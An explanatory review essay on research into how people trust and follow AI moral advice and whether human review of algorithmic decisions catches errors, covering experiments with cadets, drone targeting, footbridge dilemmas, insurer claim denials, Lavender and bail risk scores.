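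Participants trusted the AI advisors less and were less willing to rely on them for other issues. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice, which matters for a doctor who takes HealthComp's recommendation.

Whether participants agreed with the advice predicted their trust better than whether it came from a human or a machine. But people who agreed with an AI were less inclined to expect that they would agree with it again than people who agreed with a human advisor. Myers and Everett conclude that people see good advice from an AI as more likely to be a fluke. This is a problem for expert framing, which relies on people extrapolating from past success, though one good answer is much weaker evidence than three years of surgery.

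Participants also expected the AI to be utilitarian, recommending whatever produces the best total result even if that means killing someone. In the last experiment, they read the answers of four unlabelled advisors, and 48.5% picked the one that always gave the utilitarian answer as most likely to be the AI. In the first two experiments, people trusted both human and machine advisors less when the advisors recommended sacrificing someone as a means of saving others.

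A success rate describes results, so a parent who suspects that HealthComp cares only about totals may take a figure of 95% as confirmation. No one seems to have tested this, but researchers could easily do so by describing the machine's skill in other terms, such as how carefully it weighs a family's wishes.

### Showing the advice instead of praising the machine

People may trust a machine more if they can read its advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 answer the same questions after seeing one of his replies as an example of the style.

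In a pilot study, laypeople, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy compared the answers without knowing who wrote them. They rated both sets about equally useful, and when they had to pick one answer, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. Among the academics and clergy the share was 55.5%, but only eleven of them took part in this comparison, too few to show much about what experts think.

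For the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 658 people to three groups and analysed the answers of 642. Each person considered five dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | Which answer is more useful to the reader | 46.8% |
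| Both answers, without their sources | Which answer is more useful to the reader | 53.7% |

The two groups behind the rise from 27% to 47% answered different questions. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would want to hear from, and the others judged which of two texts was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change in wording may explain some of the rise. A person could easily find the AI's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human, so the rise may not show that people become more open to the machine once they see how good its advice is.

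The last two rows make a cleaner comparison because the question and the answers were the same. Naming the sources lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points. People also rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale when the sources were named, but the ratings did not reliably differ when the sources were hidden.

So some aversion remains even when the advice is good, but it is small compared with the near-unanimous preference for Dr. Jones when his record was equal to HealthComp's. The stakes were also lower. Some of the dilemmas concerned infidelity, others whether to move unattended gear on a beach, and no participant handed over a decision. In four of the dilemmas, people favored the AI less after seeing its advice. Meincke and colleagues think Appiah gave clear directions in those cases while GPT-4 stayed abstract.

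Machines also did well in other comparisons where raters didn't know the source. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than The Ethicist's. According to The Decoder's coverage of an early version, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and the two didn't differ significantly on nuance. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had American adults rate short moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans. According to The Psychologist, they tended to rate the AI's as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. The human evaluations were written by undergraduates, though, who are a weak standard for moral expertise.

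People may also be rating the prose. A reply to Aharoni and colleagues gives this explanation in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. Meincke and colleagues matched the style of their two sources to reduce this problem, but concede that participants judged the writing together with the advice.

High ratings don't mean the advice is sound, either. PsyPost quotes the researcher Maier, whose team found that language models show a stronger version of the human bias towards doing nothing, as well as a tendency to favour "yes" or "no" that people don't have. In Jason's case, the recommendation could depend on whether someone asks if the surgeon should operate or if he should hold back. Early ChatGPT had a similar weakness. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports that it argued for or against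 sacrificing one life to save five depending on the wording of the question. Someone who reads only one well-written answer can't notice this inconsistency.

### An expert that only advises

Combining the two remedies seems natural, since a machine with an excellent record that only advises should satisfy both people who worry about errors and people who want a human to decide. Testing this would require varying the machine's record and its role in the same experiment, which none of these studies does. Bigman and Gray offered people a doctor advised by a machine and also gave success rates, but never together. Kramer and colleagues varied the human override in their surveys and the success claim in their kidney experiments. Myers and Everett studied only advice, varying who gave it but not how skilled the advisor was. Meincke and colleagues also studied only advice.

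Indirect evidence suggests that expert framing would help. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, high human involvement appealed to participants partly because they expected it to be accurate, so evidence of the machine's accuracy might increase that appeal. Such evidence might also win over some of the 32 people in Bigman and Gray's study who wanted Dr. Jones to decide without any advice. But the 64 who chose the advised doctor did so without reading anything about HealthComp's record, so the appeal of the advisory role doesn't seem to depend on expert framing.

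The obvious experiment would repeat the three-way choice between HealthComp, Dr. Jones and the advised doctor, and give the machine a success rate of 95% and the unaided doctor 75%. The advised doctor's success rate is hard to specify because it depends on what he does with the advice. If each case has one right answer, yes or no, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, they will disagree in 27.5% of cases. The machine will be right in 23.75% of all cases and the doctor in the other 3.75%, so the machine will be right in about 86% of their disagreements.

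A doctor who always followed his own judgment would succeed in 75% of cases, and one who always deferred to the machine would succeed in 95%. He could do better than the machine only if he could identify the few disagreements in which he was right. So the better the machine's record, the more attractive it is as an advisor and the less reason the doctor has to overrule it. If researchers didn't tell participants the advised doctor's success rate, participants could imagine a doctor who keeps both the machine's accuracy and his own independent judgment, which would probably make the combination look better than it is.

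## How far machine advice moves the human who decides

A doctor who always followed HealthComp's advice would only be signing off on the machine's decisions, and one who never followed it would have no use for it. Most people probably follow such advice some of the time, but vignettes can't show how often.

### Measuring influence

How often the human's final decision matches the machine's recommendation doesn't show how much the machine influenced it, because the human might have made the same choice unaided. Suppose a hospital's records show only that Dr. Jones agreed with HealthComp in 90 cases out of 100. If he had already reached the same answer in all 90 before he saw the recommendation, the machine changed none of those decisions. If he had reached it in only 60, the machine changed 30.

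To tell these apart, researchers can ask for a first choice, show the advice, and ask again. The switch rate is the share who switch to the advice, among people whose first choice differed from it. It can also be calculated for one person over many cases. If Dr. Jones first disagreed with HealthComp in 40 cases and changed his mind in 30 of them, his switch rate is 75%.

When the answer is a number instead of a yes or no, researchers can use the weight of advice:

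weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advised − initial)

Suppose Dr. Jones first puts the risk of an operation at 5%, HealthComp puts it at 15%, and he then revises his estimate to 8%. The weight is (8 − 5) / (15 − 5) = 0.3, so he moved 30% of the way towards the machine's estimate. The weight is 0 if he ignores the advice and 1 if he adopts it completely. It falls below 0 if he moves away from the advice and rises above 1 if he overshoots it. The formula divides by zero when his first estimate equals the advice, so cases of initial agreement again can't be used to measure influence.

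Both measures need people to answer once before they see the advice, and this may change the answer they give afterwards. Some people stick to their first answer, while others take the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. Researchers can avoid this by skipping the first answer and randomising the advice. Suppose half of a group of surgeons are advised to operate and half are advised not to. In the first half 70% operate, and in the second 40% do. Surgeons who would operate whatever the advice add equally to both figures, and those who would never operate add to neither. The gap of 30 points is therefore the share of surgeons who follow the advice minus the share who do the opposite, so the decision depended on the advice for at least 30% of them.

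### Three months with a robot

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, asked 62 United States military cadets for answers before and after advice. The cadets were 19 years old on average and were taking a course in strategic studies. For three months they worked through simulated command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The researchers randomly gave 41 of them a humanoid robot assistant and 21 a human one.

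After the last exercise, the cadets read about a war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They had five options:

| Option | Who dies | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All the soldiers, no civilians | 6 million |
| 2 | Most of the soldiers, few civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of both | 5 million |
| 4 | Most of the civilians, few soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All the civilians, no soldiers | 4 million |

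The cadets first chose without advice. Then their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which meant option 5, and they chose again. Finally, the same assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant option 1, and they chose a third time. The recommendations were identical whether the assistant was a robot or a human.

After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answer (49%), as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human (48%). Judging by the published test statistics, all but one or two of these 30 moved towards the advice. After the opposite recommendation, 28 of the 30 changed again, and every change at this stage was towards fewer civilian deaths.

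Sixteen of the 30 ended up where they started. Tossell and colleagues describe the other 14 as having integrated the new advice into a lasting change of view, but their other figures suggest otherwise. Among all 62 cadets, 19 finished more protective of civilians than they began and only one finished less so. At least 13 of the 14 must therefore have moved back past their starting point toward the second recommendation, keeping nothing of the first.

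The 48% of cadets who changed their answer is not quite a switch rate, because it counts any change, even by one step, and because some cadets may have chosen option 5 first and had no room to move towards the advice. According to the paper, 39% of first choices were at the two extremes, split almost evenly, which would put about a dozen cadets at option 5. Without them, 30 of the remaining 50 cadets changed, or 60%. But a dozen is hard to reconcile with an average first answer of about 2.3, so the number at option 5 was probably smaller and the share who changed somewhere between 48% and 60%.

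Tossell and colleagues don't calculate a weight of advice, but the medians allow a rough illustration. The median answer rose from 2 to 3 when the assistant advised 5, so the weight is (3 − 2) / (5 − 2), or one third. This figure describes the middle of the group, not a typical cadet. About half the cadets gave the advice no weight, and the others must have given it more than a third on average for the group to move that far. The figure also assumes that the five options are evenly spaced. Counted in total deaths, the median went from 6 million to 5 million when the advice was 4 million, which makes the weight one half.

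### What the cadets wrote

The cadets also explained their choices, and several of those with the robot objected to its giving moral advice at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another said that it was a computer program and did not know moral correctness. A third found it useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets with the human assistant criticised him more personally (one called him an idiot), but none doubted that he could reason morally.

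This is the objection Bigman and Gray found among onlookers, and here the people making the decision share it. Yet the robot changed the answers of as many cadets as the human did. The paper doesn't report how many of the distrustful cadets changed their answers, and at least one said he held firm because he distrusted the machine. So we can conclude that these complaints did not make the robot detectably less influential overall, but not that people follow a machine while complaining about it.

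One reason may be that the cadets didn't think of themselves as obeying anyone. After the first recommendation, about half of those with the robot justified their choice by the number of lives saved. Statements that they were simply following their assistant never exceeded 8% of responses. The recommendation seems to have drawn their attention to total deaths, which they then treated as their own reason. A cadet can see that 4 million deaths is fewer than 6 million without believing that the robot has feelings. If advice works like this, the machine's lack of a mind, which bothers people so much when it decides, may hardly matter when it advises.

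### How much the cadet study can show

Tossell and colleagues had no group that reconsidered the dilemma without any advice, so some of the changes may come from being asked again. Being asked again can't easily explain why answers moved in opposite directions after opposite recommendations, so the advice probably had some effect. But cadets may also have guessed what the researchers expected, or taken each new message as an instruction. They had spent months in exercises where they were meant to use the assistant's information, and no lives depended on their answers.

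All the cadets also received the two recommendations in the same order. The second may have worked so well because it came last, because it was closer to what most cadets had originally thought, or because protecting civilians is part of their training. To separate these explanations, half the cadets would have had to receive the recommendation about civilians first.

The comparison between robot and human is weaker still. With groups of 41 and 21, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 26 percentage points, so the true share of cadets moved by the robot could be that much lower or higher than the share moved by the human. Tossell and colleagues planned to test whether the two were equivalent, defined as differing by less than 0.75 points on the five-point scale. The median cadet moved by only one point, so two advisers could count as equivalent even if one moved people three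 times as far as the other. The paper gives this threshold but not the result of the test.

### An adviser trained on criminals

The cadets knew their assistant well and had some reason to rely on it. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) instead tested whether people follow an algorithm they know nothing good about. They ran three online experiments in the United States and analysed the answers of the 1,593 people who passed a comprehension question.

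Each participant had to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some were recruiters who thought the stranger better qualified but felt obliged to the friend. Others were prosecutors deciding whose firm to raid, or health officials with one place to give on a list for donated kidneys. Krügel and colleagues randomised whether an adviser told them that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or unacceptable. Participants then answered on a slider from 0 (friend) to 100 (stranger), and the researchers counted anyone below 50 as favouring the friend.

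| Adviser | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable | Shift on the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% | 16.0 |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial humans | 20% | 34% | 12.8 |
| Algorithm, basis of advice unknown | 21% | 32% | 11.0 |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 15% | 36% | 17.5 |
| Convicted criminal | 28% | 27% | 1.6 |

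Krügel and colleagues found that people ignored advice from a convict but not from an algorithm that imitated convicts. An algorithm whose workings were unknown influenced people about as much as one trained on impartial people. The researchers conclude that people trust AI advisers too much and that telling them where the advice comes from does little to protect them.

The comparison with the convict deserves some caution. Krügel and colleagues collected the answers about the algorithm before those about the human convict, so participants weren't randomly assigned to one or the other. The two groups differed noticeably in their share of men, for example. The result holds when the researchers adjust for sex, age and a few attitudes, but other differences might remain. Participants may also have found the idea of an algorithm modelled on criminals so odd that they assumed it served some sensible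 purpose, or perhaps that someone had checked it.

The differences in the table between the algorithm and the impartial human are too small to be reliable. The algorithm modelled on impartial people moved the slider 3.4 points less than the human did, with a standard error of about 5, so its true influence could be much smaller than the human's or somewhat larger.

In a seminar, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) called the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". That describes human-washing well but is too strong as a summary of these experiments. The gaps in the table for the algorithms are between 11 and 21 points, so unless many participants did the opposite of what they were told, most made a decision that didn't depend on the advice. The advice was also mild, since someone told that it is acceptable to hire a friend can still hire the stranger without going against it. A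 firm recommendation might have moved more people.

About three quarters of participants said that they would have made the same judgment without the advice, while more than half thought that most other people would not have. Krügel and colleagues see this as a sign of self-deception. But if the advice determined the decision of perhaps one person in five, it is about right that a quarter admit to its influence, and the mistake lies in what they believe about everyone else. (The people who admitted it may not be the ones it moved, of course, and some may have shifted on the slider without crossing the middle.)

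### A robot that guesses

None of the experiments in the military section had a machine propose a target for a human to approve, but *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) came close. Participants flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all with a symbol marking the people below as enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and say how sure they were.

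A robot then gave its view. It had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decisions belonged to the participant. Its view was random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time. Participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. To make them take the decisions seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

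In the first experiment, 135 students did this with a life-size robot, either in the room or on a screen. When the robot disagreed with their first choice, they changed their identification in 58.3% of cases. In the second, with 423 people online, the figure was 67.3%. When the robot agreed, people changed their answers only 1% to 2% of the time, so being asked again probably explains little of the switching. Decisions to fire or withdraw followed the same pattern, and people reversed them in 61.9% of disagreements in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

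The students identified the target correctly 72% of the time on their own, but only 54% of the time after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than tossing a coin. Accuracy can fall this far even though the robot was guessing, because a guessing robot that contradicts someone who is right 65% of the time is wrong in 65% of those cases.

Could participants have noticed? If a person is right with probability p and the robot with probability r, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree with probability d, where

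1 − 2d = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2r)

The robot disagreed half the time, so d = 0.5 and the left side is zero. Then p or r must be 0.5, which means at least one of the two was guessing. Participants had no feedback to tell them which, but they seem to have suspected that they were the ones guessing. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and in the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at this task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Given those beliefs, switching wasn't foolish. Their mistake was rating the robot so highly without evidence.

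People who kept their answer despite the robot's advice had been more confident at first (66 out of 100) than those who switched (49). In the first experiment, those who switched were no more confident afterward, so the robot changed their answer without convincing them. Whether it looked human made little difference. In the online experiment, the switch rate was 65% even with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

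The experiments tested eyesight and memory, though, by asking participants whether they had seen a tick or a tilde, not whether killing was justified. They also had no human adviser for comparison, and a confident stranger might have moved people just as much. The participants were not trained officers. Still, targeting decisions in war depend heavily on such questions of fact, and people who regard the moral decision as theirs may let a machine settle the fact that determines it. Participants did show some moral restraint, since they were less willing to change their answer when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies.

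A high switch rate can be harmless or even useful if the machine is good. Suppose Dr. Jones is right 75% of the time and switches in 60% of his disagreements with HealthComp. If HealthComp is right 95% of the time, he will be right in 87% of cases. If HealthComp is right only half the time, he will be right in 60%. Patients therefore need a doctor who switches often when the machine is good and rarely when it is bad. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had no way to tell how good their machine was, and Krügel and colleagues' participants seem to have made little use of the information they were given.

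### Whether reasons matter

Chatbots give fluent arguments for their advice, unlike the drone robot and the friend-or-stranger algorithm, and this might explain why people follow them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with 1,269 Americans and the footbridge dilemma. Participants read answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, which recommended either pushing the stranger to save the five or not pushing him. The researchers removed the argument for some participants, and for some attributed the advice to "a moral advisor".

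| Adviser | Thought pushing right when advised against it | Thought pushing right when advised to do it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 18% | 75% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 19% | 78% | 59 |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 27% | 70% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 23% | 77% | 54 |

Participants found advice with reasons more plausible, but they weren't detectably more likely to follow it than advice without reasons. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing an unpleasant dilemma accept any advice that relieves them of it and afterwards tell themselves that it was convincing. That fits the results, though the study didn't measure relief.

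These gaps are several times larger than those in the 2022 experiments. Most people normally reject pushing the stranger, so the advice to push reversed the usual majority. Perhaps the gaps are larger because people hold weaker views about a bizarre accident than about whether to hire a friend. The sample may also have inflated them. It included only people who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was, and people who paid no attention to the advice were probably more likely to forget it.

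Participants also considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority than the moral adviser (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues report that the two had about the same influence. But averaged over the versions with and without reasons, the gap is about 49 points for ChatGPT and 58 for the moral adviser, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. The objection to machines may therefore have reduced ChatGPT's influence a little, but most of it remained.

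A smaller experiment in Russia found that reasons do matter. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted a classic method by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who tested whether people go along with a group that gives wrong answers. Their 165 participants included a control group that judged 18 moral dilemmas alone. The others first heard somebody else's answers, which on 12 of the dilemmas went against common moral norms. In one group, these came from six people on a video call who were secretly working for the researchers. In another, they came from what participants believed was an AI, and in a third, the AI added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. (The AI was really a set of recordings in a robotic voice, which an assistant played at the right moments.)

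Venerina and colleagues scored each person's distance from a reference answer, where a lower score means more conformity. The score was 1.56 with the AI that gave no reasons, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.12 with the human majority. The difference between the two AI versions is large (d = 0.80), but the difference between the AI with reasons and the human majority could be due to chance.

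The preprint describes this measure confusingly. It says the reference answers came from the control group, but that group heard no outside answers, so closeness to its answers would suggest independence, not conformity. Presumably the researchers measured the distance to the scripted answers, which they had designed to oppose the control group's. They also call the scripted answers deontological (based on rules and duties), yet one of their examples of the AI's reasoning recommends the option that saves more lives. Until they clarify both points, the result is only suggestive.

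If both results are right, the strangeness of the advice may explain the difference. Either answer to the footbridge dilemma is familiar, so a bare recommendation may be enough to sway people. An AI that repeatedly gives shocking verdicts without explanation looks broken, and several of the Russian participants said in interviews that it must be poorly trained. A justification makes the same verdict seem thought through. The 2025 experiment deserves more weight because it is much larger and measures influence more clearly, but it tested only one dilemma.

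Even the look of the text can matter. In *Anger Speaks Louder?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had an AI argue against the choices 147 people had first made in moral dilemmas, and measured how far their certainty shifted towards the opposite choice. Counting only changed answers would miss some of this influence, because someone can keep an answer and become much less sure of it. The AI's arguments had the same wording for everyone, but some versions appeared in speech bubbles animated to look angry, and these shifted people's certainty significantly. A doctor who reads HealthComp's warning in a flashing red box may similarly give it more weight than the evidence justifies.

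### Machine influence, or just advice

These experiments may show that machine advice keeps much of its influence even when people object to machines making the decision. Cadets doubted a robot's morals, yet the robot swayed half of their group. People who thought little of ChatGPT's authority still followed its advice on whether to kill a stranger. Myers and Everett's participants trusted artificial moral advisors less than human ones, but lower trust doesn't seem to reduce influence much. If so, giving a human the final say addresses who decides but doesn't limit the machine to a minor role.

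On the other reading, the influence is not peculiar to machines, because human advice moves people just as much. The human assistant moved as large a share of cadets as the robot, and impartial human advisers moved people at least as far as algorithms did. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, found the same for dishonesty in an experiment with 1,572 people. AI-generated advice led people to break ethical rules for profit as strongly as human advice did, even when they knew it came from an AI. If HealthComp's recommendation worries us because Dr. Jones may give in to it, we should also worry about advice from his senior colleagues.

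These readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both to some extent. The claim of equal influence is less secure, because it rests mostly on experiments, some of them small, that failed to detect a difference. Where the estimates do differ, machine advice usually has slightly less influence, but it still matters in every case.

People also seem to respond differently to advice from humans and from machines. They discounted a human adviser with a criminal record, but not an algorithm that had learned from such people. In the Russian experiment, 56% of the answers people gave aloud in front of the human majority differed from the ones they wrote down privately, compared with under 3% for the AI that gave reasons. People seem to have gone along with the group to avoid embarrassment while keeping their own opinion. They have no such reason to agree with a machine, so their agreement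 with it may be more sincere and therefore harder to correct by letting them answer in private.

A machine can also advise far more people than any colleague can. If a senior surgeon has a blind spot, it affects his own hospital, but a blind spot in HealthComp would affect every hospital that uses it. Even if the surgeon and HealthComp influenced each doctor equally, the total harm could be very different.

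It's unclear how long the influence lasts. The cadets' first shift lasted only until the next message. But *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked on a classification task with a biased AI kept making its errors after the AI was gone, including on ambiguous cases. If judges are similar, then after a court switches off a flawed algorithm, some of its judges may still decide as the algorithm would have.

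## What makes human review real or a formality

A good reviewer accepts HealthComp's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. A signature doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell the difference, so a hospital can collect one on every decision without learning whether the review does any good.

### Two reviewers with the same record

Suppose HealthComp makes 1,000 recommendations at each of two hospitals and gets 100 wrong at each. Dr. Adams reviews them at one hospital and catches 10% of the errors, while Dr. Brown reviews them at the other and catches 60%. If neither doctor rejects any correct recommendations, 90 wrong decisions go ahead under Dr. Adams and 40 under Dr. Brown.

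Patients can't see this difference. At both hospitals a licensed doctor signs every decision, which satisfies a rule that a human must have the final say. Participants in the courtroom experiments rated a brief review about as fair as a thorough one, so the public might well rate the two hospitals as equally fair. An auditor could notice that Dr. Adams rejects 1% of recommendations and Dr. Brown 6%, but the rates would match if Dr. Adams also rejected 50 sound recommendations.

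| | Dr. Adams | Dr. Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 60 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 50 | 0 |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 140 | 40 |

Dr. Adams's review now results in 40 more wrong decisions than the machine would have made alone. When the answer is yes or no, a reviewer removes an error by rejecting a wrong recommendation and creates an error by rejecting a sound one. He therefore improves on the machine only if more than half of his rejections are right, which the override rate doesn't show. To find out, the hospital needs some cases where it knows the right answer. It could, for example, slip in 20 recommendations it knows are wrong. Dr. Adams would catch about two of them and Dr. Brown about twelve.

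### What a reviewer needs

Whether a doctor ends up like Dr. Adams or like Dr. Brown depends partly on skill, but also on the conditions of the work:

- Time: a doctor who can't read the file can only agree, or disagree at random.
- Information the machine lacks: if HealthComp has the wrong child's scan and Dr. Jones sees only HealthComp's summary of it, he will reach the same wrong answer however long he thinks.
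- A judgment formed beforehand: a doctor who sees the recommendation first may look for reasons to agree with it, and then has no view of his own to compare it with.
- Authority to refuse: a doctor may spot the error and still have to pass the case on, because only a manager can change the outcome.
- No penalty for refusing: if every rejection costs him an hour of paperwork or a reprimand, he will let doubtful cases through.

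Time is the easiest of these to measure. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a report for the newsroom ProPublica, describes how software at the American health insurer Cigna flagged claims for tests and procedures that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

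Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It described the system as a way to pay routine claims faster, and said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. The timing of the reviews affects how much harm a wrong denial does, but not whether a doctor would notice it. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's rules, but a doctor could not have found out which ones in 1.2 seconds.

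The second case comes from the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender*, an article in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to them, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male, although they knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

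The Israeli army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target is legitimate under international law. Outsiders can't settle the matter, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. If the officers are right, the check could catch only one kind of error, which was marking a woman. It would not have stopped a strike on a man who merely shared a militant's name.

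### Judging before or after the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. A reviewer who has already formed a view might resist this bias better. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with mock criminal cases.

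In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants. Each case had seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, and participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. An AI (really a script) also gave a verdict, which fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half the participants gave their own judgment and then saw the AI's verdict, which they could confirm or change. The others confirmed or changed the AI's verdict first and then gave their own judgment.

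In the third case, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong verdict judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had seen it. When the people who had judged first then saw the verdict and had to confirm or change it, the share with the right answer fell to 43%. That is not reliably better than the 34% among people who dealt with the AI's verdict first. The order therefore affected what people thought much more than what they finally decided.

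Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first accepted the wrong verdict outright, and 32 gave the right answer. The remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", overruling the machine without returning to what the evidence showed. An auditor would find that 86% of the 74 had rejected the AI's mistake, and might not notice that only half of those had corrected it.

Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence, in which the AI was wrong in three of nine cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's mistake put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and people who had seen it put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Once again, judging first gave no advantage when the AI's verdict was on the screen. Only 31% of those who had judged first handled all three mistakes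 correctly, compared with 30% of the others.

The participants were not judges, and their decisions sent no one to prison. Other experiments that Agudo and colleagues review found that an early judgment made the final one more accurate, so the practice may still help in some settings. Even if it doesn't, a hospital that records Dr. Jones's first answers can calculate his switch rate and see how often he gave up a correct answer.

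Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the human decide, using the AI for a second opinion, and having another person settle disagreements. This would take more staff time than the usual arrangement, in which the official only confirms or changes the machine's assessment.

### Rules that take the reviewer for granted

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that a reviewer will catch errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies depends on.

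A ban on solely automated decisions, such as the EU's data protection rule, is the easiest requirement to get around because an agency can add an official who approves everything. A requirement to use discretion demands more of the official, but Green cites research in which people rejected accurate recommendations and relied on inaccurate ones. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were.

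The rules on meaningful involvement are meant to exclude rubber-stamping, but they don't define what should replace it. Under them, the reviewer should generally be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that meeting these expectations produces better decisions. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

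Green also sees a contradiction in asking officials to oversee an algorithm. A government adopts the algorithm because it predicts better than officials do, then asks the same officials to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. A similar problem arose in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence.

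Green's second criticism is that rules requiring human oversight make flawed algorithms look safe, which Chen and colleagues later called human-washing. He thinks an agency should fix or stop using an algorithm that often needs to be overruled. He proposes that before using any algorithm, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval.

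Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks done by people with no professional training. Some people in these studies defer to the machine too much, and others overrule it too much. Both findings can hold, since someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad will make both mistakes, but the two mistakes call for different remedies. Institutions should make refusal easier if reviewers mainly defer, but doing so would cause harm if reviewers mainly overrule sound advice.

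### Judges who overrule the score

American courts provide the best evidence on which mistake professionals make more often. Many give judges a recommendation and a risk score computed from facts such as a defendant's criminal record and age.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without payment on a promise to return to court. Court staff calculated a score for every case but showed it to the judge only if the case number was even. Among the first 1,891 cases, showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

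Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations in a slightly updated version of the same data. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in 30.1% when the judge did not. So the judge would have agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them, and the score changed a net 5.6% of decisions.

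Working out whether those changes helped is harder, because nobody knows whether a person held on cash bail would have come back to court without it. Randomisation provides a way around this. For missed court dates, count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misses court, and cash bail for someone who would have returned. The error rate is

errors = (share who would return − share given a signature bond who returned) + share given a signature bond who missed court

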